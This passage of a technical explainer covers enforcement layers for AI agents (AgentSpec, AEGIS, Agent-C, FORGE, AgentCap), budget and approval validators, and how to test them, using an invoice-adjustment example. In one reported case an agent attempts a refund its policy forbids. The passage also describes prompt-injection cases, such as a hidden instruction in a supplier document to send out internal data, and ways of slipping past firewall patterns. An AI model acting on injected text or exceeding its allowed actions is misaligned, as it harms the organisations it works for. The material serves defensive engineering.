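McGuinness's basic draft leaves three tasks to the separate runtime profile: making a fresh check at the time of the action, tying permissions to particular tools, and recording each enforcement decision. Before each consequential write, an accounting system that uses the profile requests a permit from a "policy decision point", a service that evaluates requests. The service takes the mission's current state into account, so a revocation can take effect before the old token expires.

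McGuinness considers the basic draft sufficient for low-risk work with short-lived tokens and narrow authority. An agent that takes consequential actions on its own also needs the runtime layer. Even with that layer, an agent whose mission permits it to read invoices and send messages may be able to put confidential invoice data into a permitted message. The draft's limits can't express a rule such as "may read secrets and write documents, but may not write secrets into documents".

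### Keeping the record

For each decision, the enforcement point should record the mission, the version of its rules, the call, the result and the reason. Without the version, an investigator might compare an October adjustment with a limit that somebody changed in November.

Yuan and colleagues' firewall signs each log record and includes a hash of the one before it. If somebody edits an old record, its hash no longer matches the value stored in the next one. Deleting the last few records is harder to detect because the remaining chain is still consistent. The latest hash should therefore also be stored on another system. The log covers only calls that reached the firewall, so an adjustment made through a direct database connection leaves no record there.

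### AgentSpec's rules and results

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, provide a small language for writing action checks. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions called predicates, and an enforcement. A rule for the invoice mission might look like this:

```
rule @inspect_large_adjustment
trigger
  post_adjustment
check
  !amount_under_500
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and a programmer writes `amount_under_500` as a Python function. When the agent is about to post an adjustment and every condition is true, the software asks the user whether to proceed. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or ask the model to reconsider. That last option returns the decision to the model, so it is a poor choice for a limit that may no longer be in the model's context.

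Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. AgentSpec evaluates rules before an action, after the agent has seen the action's result, and when the agent finishes its task.

AgentSpec lets an action go ahead unless a rule stops it. If the finance team forgets to write a rule for refunds, AgentSpec will allow refunds, whereas the eight-step check refuses any action without a permission. The team can make AgentSpec refuse by default too, by writing one rule that stops any action the mission doesn't list.

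Wang and colleagues tested the system in three domains, using rules written by people and rules written by OpenAI's o1, then a leading model.

| Domain | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | flagged 333 of 422 programs | flagged 87.26% of risky code |
| Household robot tasks | no hazardous tasks completed | precision 95.56%, recall 70.96% |
| Self-driving cars | complied with the law in all 8 scenarios | prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

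The code test consisted of 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent often refused on its own, but it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The handwritten rules flagged 79% of these programs, while Wang and colleagues claim that AgentSpec caught more than 90%. The difference comes from two categories, with 58 programs between them, in which the agent's code did not contain the hazard. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.

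Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program leaks secrets indirectly, for example through the time it takes to run. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in this category. Wang and colleagues also inspected the flagged programs and let 17% of them run because they judged them harmless.

In the robot test, one hazardous task was to pour water onto a laptop. Without AgentSpec, the agent completed 0% to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With handwritten rules it completed none, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules written by o1 were less reliable. They were usually right when they flagged a task as hazardous (95.56% precision), but they missed about 29% of the hazardous tasks (70.96% recall).

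The perfect results came from rules that people had written for known dangers. Wang and colleagues based the code rules on the test set's descriptions of each risk, and took the driving rules from the same earlier project as the driving scenarios. A finance team can often write similar rules, since it knows in advance that adjustments of $500 or more must involve a person, but it will have more trouble writing rules for hazards it hasn't thought of.

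### A firewall with JSON Schema policies

AEGIS, a firewall by Yuan and colleagues, puts each intercepted call through three stages. It first collects all the text in the arguments, including text in objects nested up to 32 levels deep, and treats the call as suspicious if there is more than it can collect. It then compares the text with 22 patterns associated with attacks, such as database injection and references to password files. Finally, it checks the call against policies written in JSON Schema, which it prepares once and keeps in memory for later calls.

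For the invoice mission, the last stage matters most. A request to post $740 contains no suspicious text, so the patterns won't catch it. A schema for the tool's arguments can:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["amount"],
  "properties": {
    "amount": { "type": "number",
                "exclusiveMinimum": -500, "exclusiveMaximum": 500 }
  }
}
```

The lower bound stops large credits. If the controller reduces the limit to $300, the firewall also has to replace the copy of the schema in memory, or it will keep permitting $450. The schema can't look up the invoice's issue date or whether the controller has revoked the mission, so other code has to do that.

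Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks they compiled from published techniques, and it blocked them all. Its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence, because a system that misses 6% of similar attacks has about a 5% chance of blocking 48 in a row. The same calculation gives much weaker limits for each type of attack, because some types had only a few cases.

| Type of attack | Blocked | Highest miss rate compatible with the result |
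|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (hostile database commands) | 11 of 11 | 24% |
| Prompt injection | 11 of 11 | 24% |
| Shell injection (hostile system commands) | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| Path traversal (escaping a permitted folder) | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Access to sensitive files | 6 of 6 | 39% |
| Hiding text in deeply nested arguments | 3 of 3 | 63% |
| Sending data out | 2 of 2 | 78% |
| All attacks | 48 of 48 | 6% |

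These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. AEGIS is open source, so an attacker can read its patterns and look for wording they don't cover. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. They also report one combined result for all three stages, so it is unclear how many attacks the JSON Schema policies would have stopped on their own.

AEGIS also wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, an agent making 50 harmless calls has about a 45% chance of at least one wrongful stop (1 − 0.988^50), if errors are independent. Six errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the plausible range is roughly 20% to 73%.

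However, all six errors had the same cause. Each involved a legitimate database query that used "or" to combine conditions, which made it resemble a common attack. An agent that never writes such queries might have no trouble, but one that looks for invoices that are "unpaid or disputed" could be stopped every time it runs the query. An administrator can make an exception for one tool without turning off the rule everywhere, but must then make sure the exception doesn't let real attacks through.

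In a run of 1,000 calls on a local installation, Yuan and colleagues found that the firewall added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median delay, 50 calls would take less than half a second longer in total, while a single model response commonly takes between 1 and 30 seconds. Checking the mission with a remote authorization server before each posting would add a longer delay.

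## Limits that depend on earlier actions

Suppose the agent posts forty adjustments of $499 each. Every one is under $500, so the action check permits them all, and together they change the ledger by $19,960. A hostile invoice may have caused this, or the agent may have split one large correction into pieces small enough to pass. The enforcement point can't detect either case unless it keeps a record of the agent's earlier actions.

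McGuinness's mission draft defines no budget or call count because it includes only limits that a party named in it can enforce. Its `max_amount` applies to each action separately, and `max_derivations` counts the tokens the server issues, not the calls an agent makes with them. At one posting every two seconds, forty adjustments take 80 seconds, so a single 300-second token covers them all. The draft refers to an experimental companion, *Mission Consumption Metering*, for cumulative limits and the metering they need.

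A June post on McGuinness's blog, *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* (2026), gives an idea of what such limits could look like. It proposes `max_budget` for total spending, `max_calls` for the number of calls of a given kind and `max_duration` for the time since the mission took effect. The controller might add this to the invoice mission:

```json
"max_budget": { "amount": "5000.00", "currency": "USD" }
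```

The agent could then post ten adjustments of $499, and the validator would refuse the eleventh. The organisation still has to decide how to count credits. If the validator adds signed amounts, a debit of $499 and a credit of $499 cancel out, so the agent can post any number of such pairs. Adding absolute values prevents this.

### What the validator has to remember

Each kind of rule needs its own record of the past.

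| Rule | What the validator has to remember |
|---|---|
| Adjustments may total at most $5,000 | The amounts posted so far and the amounts of calls in progress |
| A manager must approve an adjustment of $500 or more before the agent posts it | Each approval, with its invoice and amount, and whether the agent has used it |
| The agent may not take a payment recipient from a supplier's text | Where each value came from |

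This record belongs outside the mission document. *Mission Declaration v0.1*, a specification for signed mission documents, defines the document as a root for policy and has the verifier track budget use elsewhere. A running total inside the document would also change the document's hash after every posting.

The record has to survive a restart. If restarting the validator resets the total to zero, the agent gets another $5,000. The same thing can happen when an approved expansion creates a successor mission, if the validator keeps the total under the old mission's identifier and starts a new total for the successor.

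### Two calls and one remaining balance

Agents often make several tool calls in parallel. If the agent has already posted $4,400 of its $5,000 limit and requests adjustments of $450 and $400 at the same time, either adjustment would fit, but together they would exceed the limit by $250.

| Step | Validator reads the total, then updates it later | Validator reserves the amount in one step |
|---|---|---|
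| Check the $450 call | $600 left, permit | reserve $450, leaving $150 |
| Check the $400 call | $600 still left, permit | $150 left, refuse |
| Total after posting | $5,250 | $4,850 |

In the middle column, both checks read the balance before either posting updates it. Each check is correct for the balance it read, but the agent still exceeds its budget by $250. A test that sends one call at a time won't reveal this error.

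The remedy is to make the comparison and the reservation a single indivisible, or atomic, operation. A database can do this with one statement:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET reserved = reserved + 450
WHERE mission = 'q3-invoices'
  AND posted + reserved + 450 <= 5000;
```

If the statement changes a row, the validator has reserved the $450 and can let the call through. Otherwise, it refuses the call. When two such statements arrive together, the database makes the second wait for the first. At the usual settings, it then compares the limit with the updated total.

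Once the accounting system confirms the posting, the validator moves the $450 from `reserved` to `posted`. If the accounting system rejects the posting, perhaps because the invoice is closed, the validator releases the reservation and the agent can use the $450 elsewhere. When the exact price of an action isn't known in advance, such as a purchase with unknown shipping costs, the validator reserves the highest possible price and releases the difference afterwards.

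### Retries and lost replies

Suppose the agent posts a $450 adjustment and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent has no confirmation that the adjustment is in the ledger. If it tries again, the accounting system may post a second $450, or the validator may count one posting twice against the budget.

The enforcement software can attach an identifier, called an idempotency key, to the intended adjustment and send the same key with every retry. When the key arrives again, the accounting system returns the earlier result without posting again, and the validator makes no second reservation. The accounting system and the validator must both refuse a known key that arrives with a different amount. The model shouldn't choose the key, because it could produce a new one for each retry.

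Reservations usually expire so a crashed agent doesn't lock up the budget forever. Automatic expiry is risky when the reply was lost, because the $450 may already be in the ledger when the validator returns it to the budget. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) treats the uncertain outcome as a separate problem for the executing system to handle. The cautious approach is to hold the reservation until the validator looks up the key in the ledger, even if the agent runs short of budget in the meantime.

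A reversal should be treated differently from a failed posting. If the agent posts $450 and later cancels it with an opposite entry, both entries should count toward a limit meant to bound how much the agent changes. Returning the money to the budget would let the agent post and cancel adjustments without end.

### Budgets shared with sub-agents

In McGuinness's example, nobody may delegate the posting of adjustments. If the controller allowed it, the agent could give each of three sub-agents a mission with the full $5,000 budget. Each sub-agent's mission would be within the parent's, since its budget is no larger, but together they could post $15,000. McGuinness also warns that the delegation limit `max_depth` bounds the length of a chain of sub-agents, but not how many sub-agents one agent may have.

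The three sub-agents can draw on a single balance, using the same atomic reservation as parallel calls, but every posting then depends on one shared store. Or the parent can split its budget, for example into $2,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and subtract each share from its own balance when it delegates. The sub-agents can then work without contacting a shared store, but one may run out while another has money left.

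*EP Bounded Capabilities*, an Internet-Draft from September 2026, limits what a deployment may claim when several executors can use the same grant. The executors must all rely on one atomic store. Otherwise, the deployment must restrict the grant to one executor or promise only a budget per executor. This matters for designs that work offline, such as *Mission Declaration v0.1*, which lets a verifier without a connection rely on a stored copy of the mission. If two verifiers are disconnected, neither can check how much the other has let through.

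### Approval before posting

Now suppose the controller extends the mission so that the agent may post $500 or more once a manager has approved that adjustment. In temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, the rule is:

```
G( post(i, a) and |a| >= 500  ->  P approve(i, a) )
```

`G` means "at every point" and `P` means "at some earlier point". For any invoice `i` and amount `a`, a large posting requires an earlier approval of the same amount for the same invoice. The validator applies the rule each time the agent asks to post.

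| Step | Event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to post $740 to invoice 1041 | refuse, no approval yet |
| 2 | Manager approves $740 for invoice 1041 | record the approval |
| 3 | Agent asks to post $740 to invoice 1042 | refuse, the approval is for 1041 |
| 4 | Agent asks to post $740 to invoice 1041 | permit |
| 5 | Agent asks to post $740 to invoice 1041 again | permit |

The controller almost certainly did not want step 5. The rule still holds because the approval is still in the past, so one approval lets the agent post $740 any number of times. A better rule requires that the agent has not posted this adjustment *since* the manager approved it. The validator would then refuse step 5 until the manager approved a second adjustment.

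Two parallel calls can both find the same unused approval, just as they can both read the same balance. *EP Bounded Execution* (Schrock, 2026) uses a single store to check whether a step is currently allowed and to atomically reserve or use up the right to take it.

Some ordering rules require the agent to do something after an action. For example, if the agent must notify the controller after each posting, the validator can't refuse a posting because the notice is missing, since the agent could still send it. The validator can only check for missing notices at a deadline or when the mission ends.

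### Agent-C: ordering rules during generation

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces a developer's rules about which tool calls must come before or after others. The rules can refer to a call's arguments, its output and the current state of the tools. One rule for an online shop lets the agent read an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

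Agent-C keeps a trace of every call, with its inputs and outputs. While the model is still writing a new call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace extended with that call into a logical formula, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the call would break a rule. With an open-weight model, it can have the model regenerate a single argument or function name. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to request the whole call again. It stops after a set number of attempts.

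Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, with ordinary and malicious customers. They compared it with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the agent's output. The table shows average compliance with the rules on tool use.

| Agent's model | No guardrail | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
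|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 37.79% | 73.8% | 82.27% | 100% |
| Closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.56% | not given | not given | 100% |

A system that blocks every call that breaks its rules should reach 100% compliance, so the share of tasks the agents still completed is more informative. That share rose from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. On the shop tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B completed 25.52% without a guardrail, 53.31% with Agent-C, 37.39% with AgentSpec and only 9.57% with DynaGuard.

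Part of that gain comes from how Kamath and colleagues define task completion. They count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so an unguarded agent that solves the customer's problem by breaking a rule gets no credit. But the low DynaGuard figure shows that adding a guardrail doesn't raise the score by itself.

In one malicious case, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy forbids this and the agent's instructions included the policy, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund anyway. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

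### FORGE: tracing what influenced an action

Agent-C's trace lists calls in order, but when several agents work at once, an earlier event may have had nothing to do with a later one. FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), instead records a graph of messages, tool calls and results that links each event to the later events it may have influenced.

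Rules are in Datalog, a logic language from database research. This one blocks an action that sends data outside the organisation if both untrusted text and confidential data may have influenced it:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Two more rules define `Tainted`. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event. The second rule is recursive, so FORGE can follow the influence of untrusted input through any number of steps, including messages between agents. `HasSecret` works the same way.

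In Palumbo and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, and tries to send an email. FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both the document and the file. If the agent had read only a public document, FORGE would have allowed the same email. Before each action, FORGE collects the relevant facts and evaluates the rules. A denial overrides a permission, and if no rule applies, FORGE uses the deployment's default.

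A link in the graph means only that one event may have influenced another, so some rules are too broad. If the finance team labels every invoice as untrusted and denies every tainted posting, the agent can't post anything, because it has to read an invoice before it can correct one. The team would need a narrower rule, such as denying a tainted posting only if no manager has approved it.

Missing labels have the opposite effect, because Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. If somebody forgets to label a new source of text as untrusted, nothing that depends on it becomes tainted, and FORGE lets the email through. Forgetting to record an approval is safe, because a rule that requires approval then denies the action.

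In the paper's first version, from February 2026, Palumbo and colleagues described the system as a policy compiler called PCAS and reported that compliance on customer-service tasks rose from 48% to 93%. The abstract and introduction of the current version no longer give those figures, so they are best read as results for the earlier system. Palumbo and colleagues now emphasise AgentDojo, where they report that FORGE stops attacks about as well as existing information-flow defences, with differences within the variation between runs, and that agents complete substantially more tasks. They also applied FORGE to customer service and to approval workflows with several agents.

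### AgentCap: a permit for each call

AgentCap combines order, data origin and call counts in one check. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place a policy engine between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, the engine decides whether to issue a short-lived signed token for it, and a separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. Their banking policy contains this grant, shown here without a few lines:

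```
grant send_money {
  intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [get_balance]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

`requires` makes the agent hold a valid token for `get_balance` before it can get one for `send_money`. This is weaker than an Agent-C rule, which can test the earlier call's output. Holding the `get_balance` token doesn't show that the agent read the balance or that the balance was sufficient.

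`bound_params` protects the recipient. AgentCap records which values came from trusted sources, such as the user's request, and which came from untrusted text. It rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted text, but accepts one the user also named. This avoids FORGE's difficulty with invoices, because the agent can read a hostile document and still pay the right person. The method suits values the agent copies, such as recipients and passwords. But an adjustment is usually a difference the agent calculates, so the $320 may not appear in any source.

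`budget: 1` limits a token to one call. The agent can still make the forty adjustments by requesting a new token each time, because none of the seven conditions for issuing a token depends on how many were issued earlier. When an agent delegates a token, the copy's budget can't exceed the original's, but this rule alone doesn't limit the total budget across several sub-agents.

The engine also keeps a trust score for each agent, starting at 0.8 by default. Every refused call reduces the score by 30%, even when an honest agent is refused because of a badly written rule. Three refusals in a row bring it below 0.3, at which point AgentCap revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates it. With the grant above, a single refusal blocks payments, since the score falls to 0.56 and `send_money` requires 0.8. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap to full trust, so the agent would need 79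 of them before it could pay anyone again.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran AgentCap on AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases, and on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark with 1,054.

| Test and agent's model | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
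| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some attacks succeeded by producing only a misleading text answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect or a source that nobody had labelled.

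On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents completed 78.35% of tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent without attacks. The comparison gives AgentCap an advantage because its developers wrote the policies by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, while a model wrote Progent's policies as each task began. For InjecAgent, AgentCap's developers also used a list that matched each task to its legitimate tool. They fixed the policies before the tests and wrote no rules for particular attacks, but an organisation whose agents receive unfamiliar requests shouldn't expect the same completion rates. Each figure comes from a single run.

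### A permission that no agent can obtain

Rules about order can conflict with rules about combinations. In AgentCap's language, a careless author might write this for the invoice mission:

```
grant read_invoice    { deny_groups: [supplier_text] }
grant post_adjustment { requires: [read_invoice]
                        deny_groups: [ledger_write] }
deny_combination separate { supplier_text + ledger_write }
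```

To post an adjustment, the agent must hold a token for reading invoices. But the last rule forbids holding both tokens, so AgentCap refuses every request to post, a mistake that security tests alone wouldn't reveal.

Before deployment, AgentCap's analyser determines which permissions an agent can hold together and compares the result with the prerequisites. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it checked all 28 pairs, found six forbidden ones and showed that no agent could obtain `delete_customer`. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao then corrected a similar mistake in their banking policy. The analyser confirmed that an agent could get every permission needed for each of the six declared workflows, such as paying a bill.

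It also checks for dangerous pairs of permissions, such as access to confidential data together with a way to send messages outside. It found none in either policy. However, it checks only whether an agent can hold both permissions at the same time. If an agent reads confidential data, lets the token for that access expire and then requests one for sending email, it may never hold both at once, although the data is still in the model's context. FORGE's `HasSecret` rule covers this case because it depends on what the agent has read, not on which tokens are still valid.

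### Latency, instrumentation and correct rules

The checks can be fast. AgentCap took a median of 0.07 milliseconds to issue a token and 0.15 milliseconds to verify a chain of three delegations. Checking a shared budget takes longer because the validator has to contact the store that holds the balance, where parallel postings have to wait for one another. Agent-C can take longer still when it rejects a call, because the model has to generate another. FORGE does more work as recorded events accumulate, so a mission with thousands of invoices needs a policy on which events to keep.

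Connecting the validator to everything it has to observe is usually the larger part of the work. To check that an order belongs to a customer, Agent-C needs a function that looks it up in the shop's database. FORGE needs every message and result, with its dependencies, and AgentCap needs labels for the fields that each tool returns. A running total has to include everything the agent posts, by any route. If the agent also uses `ledger.import` and that tool doesn't report to the same counter, the total will omit those postings and the validator will calculate that most of the budget is left.

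More expressive rules are also easier to get wrong, as one of Kamath and colleagues' examples shows. The shop's policy lets an agent identify a customer by email or by name and postcode, but the printed rule accepts only the email lookup. Unless another rule covers the second method, the agent will have to turn away customers who identify themselves by name and postcode.

The refund rule, by contrast, is too permissive. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal rule tests whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card", but doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. It would therefore allow a request to send a refund to somebody else's card, though the refund tool may reject it.

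## Testing the validator

A validator can have bugs, and each bug affects every mission it checks. People usually look for these bugs first with unit tests, which run one piece of code on one input and compare the result with the expected one. The tests below start from the valid invoice mission on 20 October 2026 and change one thing at a time.

| Change to the mission document | Expected result |
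|---|---|
| None | accept |
| `expires` is "2026-10-20", the day of the check | accept |
| `expires` is "2026-10-19" | `expired` |
| `expires` is "2026-11-31", which doesn't exist | `invalid_date` |
| `issued_from` and `issued_to` are both "2026-09-30" | accept |
| `issued_from` is "2026-10-01" | `dates_reversed` |
| `adjust_below_usd` is 10000 | accept |
| `adjust_below_usd` is 10000.01 | `out_of_range` |
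| `adjust_below_usd` is "500", a string | `wrong_type` |
| `adjust_below_usd` is missing | `missing_field` |
| An extra field, `suplier`, is present | `unknown_field` |
| The accounting system no longer offers `adjustments.post` | `not_registered` |

The action check needs tests too. Here the starting point is a $320 adjustment to an invoice issued on 14 August.

| Change to the call or its circumstances | Expected result |
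|---|---|
| None | permit |
| The amount is $499.99 | permit |
| The amount is $500.00 | `adjust_below_usd` |
| The amount is $500.01 | `adjust_below_usd` |
| The amount is a credit of $499.99 | permit |
| The amount is a credit of $4,000.00 | `adjust_below_usd` |
| The amount is 320.00 euros | `adjust_below_usd` |
| The invoice date is 30 June | `issued_from` |
| The invoice date is 1 July | permit |
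| The invoice date is 30 September | permit |
| The invoice date is 1 October | `issued_to` |
| The agent makes the call on 31 December | permit |
| The agent makes the call on 1 January 2027 | `mission not in force` |
| The controller has revoked the mission | `mission not in force` |
| The action is `ledger.import` | `action not permitted` |
| The permission has a new limit, `supplier` | `unknown limit: supplier` |

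Schema libraries report errors in their own words, so codes such as `wrong_type` assume a few lines of code that translate them.

A validator that refused everything would pass 18 of these 28 tests. The other 10 check that the validator allows legitimate work, and several of them use cases close to the point where it should refuse. A test with $320 wouldn't reveal that the code wrongly refused $499.99.

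Each invalid case has only one fault. If a document had both a missing limit and an expired date, a test that expected only a refusal would still pass after somebody deleted one of the two checks. Comparing error codes prevents a similar problem in tests that use the real date instead of a fixed one. From 1 January, the validator would refuse every call because the mission had expired, so a $500.00 test that expected only a refusal would pass without testing the amount.

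### A missing rule in a well-covered function

A coverage tool records which lines of code ran during the tests. AWS Labs' coverage listing for its mission validator, from the build of 15 June, gives 93% for a file with 245 statements. The tool, coverage.py, was also tracking branches, the alternative paths after each condition, so the 93% combines statement and branch coverage.

The listing marks twelve branches that no test took. Ten reject input, mostly because a value has the wrong type, such as a budget that isn't an object. The other two accept valid input. One stores the interval when an operator asks for a checkpoint every so many seconds. The tests tried only invalid intervals, so that line never ran, and every test would have passed even if it stored the wrong value. The other accepts a valid list of the observations that a step should produce, which the tests never submitted.

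A function that the tests covered almost completely has a more serious problem. It checks a mission's budget, which caps the number of iterations and the running time in seconds. Either cap can be −1, meaning "uncapped". In the function's description, AWS Labs states that at least one cap must be positive, and that the function rejects two uncapped values with the reason `at_least_one_cap_required`. But the code checks each cap separately, so it accepts −1 for both.

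Coverage can't reveal this, because it measures only the lines that exist. The tests ran every line of this function except the refusal of a budget that isn't an object, and running that one too wouldn't have helped. To find a missing rule, a tester has to work from the description and write a test for everything it promises. With pytest, a common testing tool for Python, two short tests are enough here:

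```python
def test_refuses_two_uncapped_values():
    budget = {"max_iterations": -1, "max_wall_clock_seconds": -1}
    with pytest.raises(MissionValidationError) as error:
        validate_budget(budget, [], {})
    assert error.value.details["reason"] == "at_least_one_cap_required"

def test_accepts_one_uncapped_value():
    budget = {"max_iterations": -1, "max_wall_clock_seconds": 3600}
    assert validate_budget(budget, [], {}) == budget
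```

As printed, the function returns the uncapped budget, so the first test fails. The second test guards against a fix that rejects every −1.

The harm depends on the code that uses the caps. In AWS Labs' *Coverage for mcp/mission/decide.py* (2026), a listing from the same build, the function that decides whether a mission continues ignores any cap set to −1 and doesn't check for two uncapped values. A mission can still end when it meets its criteria or goes too long without progress.

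The no-progress rule is weaker if the operator lets a language model revise the plan, because the function then allows a revision before it stops a stalled mission. It returns "adjust" instead of "terminate" as long as the mission keeps repeating the same tool calls or meets a new error on each iteration. Without a cap, such a mission could continue indefinitely if a program kept requesting iterations. AWS Labs' engine runs only one iteration per request.

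The current product may not have this defect. AWS Labs may have added the check since June, or the code that calls the function may reject the combination. The developers may also have dropped the rule on purpose and forgotten to update the description. An engineer can check by running the test on the latest version and then trying to start a mission with both caps at −1, through the server and through the command-line program.

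The same function drops any budget field it doesn't recognise. An operator who sets `max_cost_usd` to 50 gets no error and no cost limit. AWS Labs leaves cost limits to account-level tools because it considers live cost figures too inaccurate, but an operator who hasn't read that explanation could believe the limit works.

### Testing properties with generated inputs

People tend to write unit tests for the mistakes they expect. In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a library such as Hypothesis for Python generates many inputs, looking for one that breaks the rule. When the library finds a failing input, it tries to simplify it, so the tester might see an adjustment of $1 instead of $3,817.46.

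One such rule is that lowering a limit never permits a new call:

```python
@given(call=calls(), a=limits(), b=limits())
def test_lower_limit_permits_nothing_new(call, a, b):
    low, high = min(a, b), max(a, b)
    if permits(call, limit=low):
        assert permits(call, limit=high)
```

The tester writes the generators `calls` and `limits`. The test can expose a validator that compares amounts as text, because that validator permits $300 under a limit of $500 but refuses it under a limit of $1,000. It won't expose a validator that fails to take the absolute value, because a $4,000 credit passes under every positive limit.

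Code that compares missions should satisfy several properties. Each of them is weak on its own, as the last column shows.

| Property | Meaning | Useless code that still satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment is reflexive | Every mission is within itself | Always answers "yes" |
| Containment is transitive | If A is within B and B is within C, A is within C | Always answers "yes", or always "no" |
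| Containment agrees with the action check | If A is within B, B permits every call that A permits | Always answers "no" |
| An intersection is no wider than either mission | The intersection of A and B is within A and within B | Always returns a mission that permits nothing |

Together, the three containment properties rule out code that always gives the same answer. For intersections, the tester should also check that the result permits any call that both A and B permit.

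Transitivity can fail in code that looks harmless. If a programmer lets amounts differ by one cent to allow for rounding, a limit of $500.01 counts as within $500.00, and $500.02 counts as within $500.01, but $500.02 doesn't count as within $500.00. Each agent in a chain of sub-agents could then raise the limit by a cent.

The generator should favour amounts near the $500.00 limit. If it picks amounts evenly between $0.00 and $10,000.00, it will pick exactly $500.00 about once in a million tries, so a run of 1,000 calls has about a 0.1% chance of testing that boundary. One random mission is also rarely within another, so to test transitivity it's better to generate mission C, narrow it to get B and narrow B to get A.

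AWS Labs has a property test that checks whether its decision function returns the same verdict whenever it receives the same session, iteration and time. A function that always returned "continue" would pass this test.

A stronger property is that a mission may complete only if it has met every required criterion. The June code doesn't guarantee this. It loops over the results recorded for the current iteration, not over the mission's criteria, so it misses any required criterion that has no result. If the list of results is empty, and no cap or other stopping rule applies first, the function returns "complete". This can't happen in practice if the engine always supplies a result for each criterion. A test of the whole loop would show whether it does.

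Testers can also require that the validator either accepts a JSON value or rejects it with a structured error, whatever the value is. The June validator breaks this rule for the checkpoint setting `{"kind": []}`. Python can't look up a list in a set of permitted strings, so it raises a general `TypeError` without the error code and details that other programs expect. The mission doesn't start, but unless a caller has already checked the type, the operator gets a confusing error.

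Properties need more care when a validator keeps a record of earlier calls. Suppose the invoice mission also limits the total of all adjustments to $1,000, and the controller considers lowering the limit on each adjustment from $500 to $300.

| Requested adjustment | With the $500 limit | With the $300 limit |
|---|---|---|
| $450 | permit, total $450 | refuse |
| $450 | permit, total $900 | refuse |
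| $200 | refuse, total would be $1,100 | permit, total $200 |

With the lower limit, the validator permits a $200 adjustment that it would otherwise have refused. Neither version has a bug. The property holds when two validators have the same record of earlier calls, but not when they merely receive the same sequence of requests, because their records soon differ.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would detect a mistake in the validator. A tool makes a small change to the validator, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests again. A failing test kills the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the tests probably have a gap.

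For example, the invoice mission permits adjustments to invoices issued on or before 30 September. A mutant could change `<=` to `<` in the date comparison, which would exclude invoices issued on 30 September, the last day of the quarter. Only a test with an invoice from that day can kill this mutant. The table lists seven changes to the action check from earlier and, for each change, a test that kills it.

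| Change to the code | Test that kills the mutant |
|---|---|
| `inv.issued <= v` becomes `inv.issued < v` | Invoice issued on 30 September |
| `abs(call.amount) < v` becomes `abs(call.amount) <= v` | $500.00 |
| `abs(call.amount)` becomes `call.amount` | Credit of $4,000.00 |
| The currency test disappears | 320.00 euros |
| `today > mission.expires` becomes `today >= mission.expires` | Call on 31 December |
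| The code skips a limit it doesn't recognise | New limit, `supplier` |
| The code permits an action without a permission | `ledger.import` |

A test suite with only the $320 and $740 adjustments would run 8 of the 11 statements in the `decide` function but kill none of these seven mutants. It would kill cruder ones, such as a mutant that permits everything.

Some mutants survive because they don't change the validator's behaviour. If the ledger works in whole cents, "less than 500" and "at most 499.99" permit the same amounts, so no test using a valid adjustment can distinguish them. Somebody has to review the surviving mutants and decide which ones reveal a missing test.

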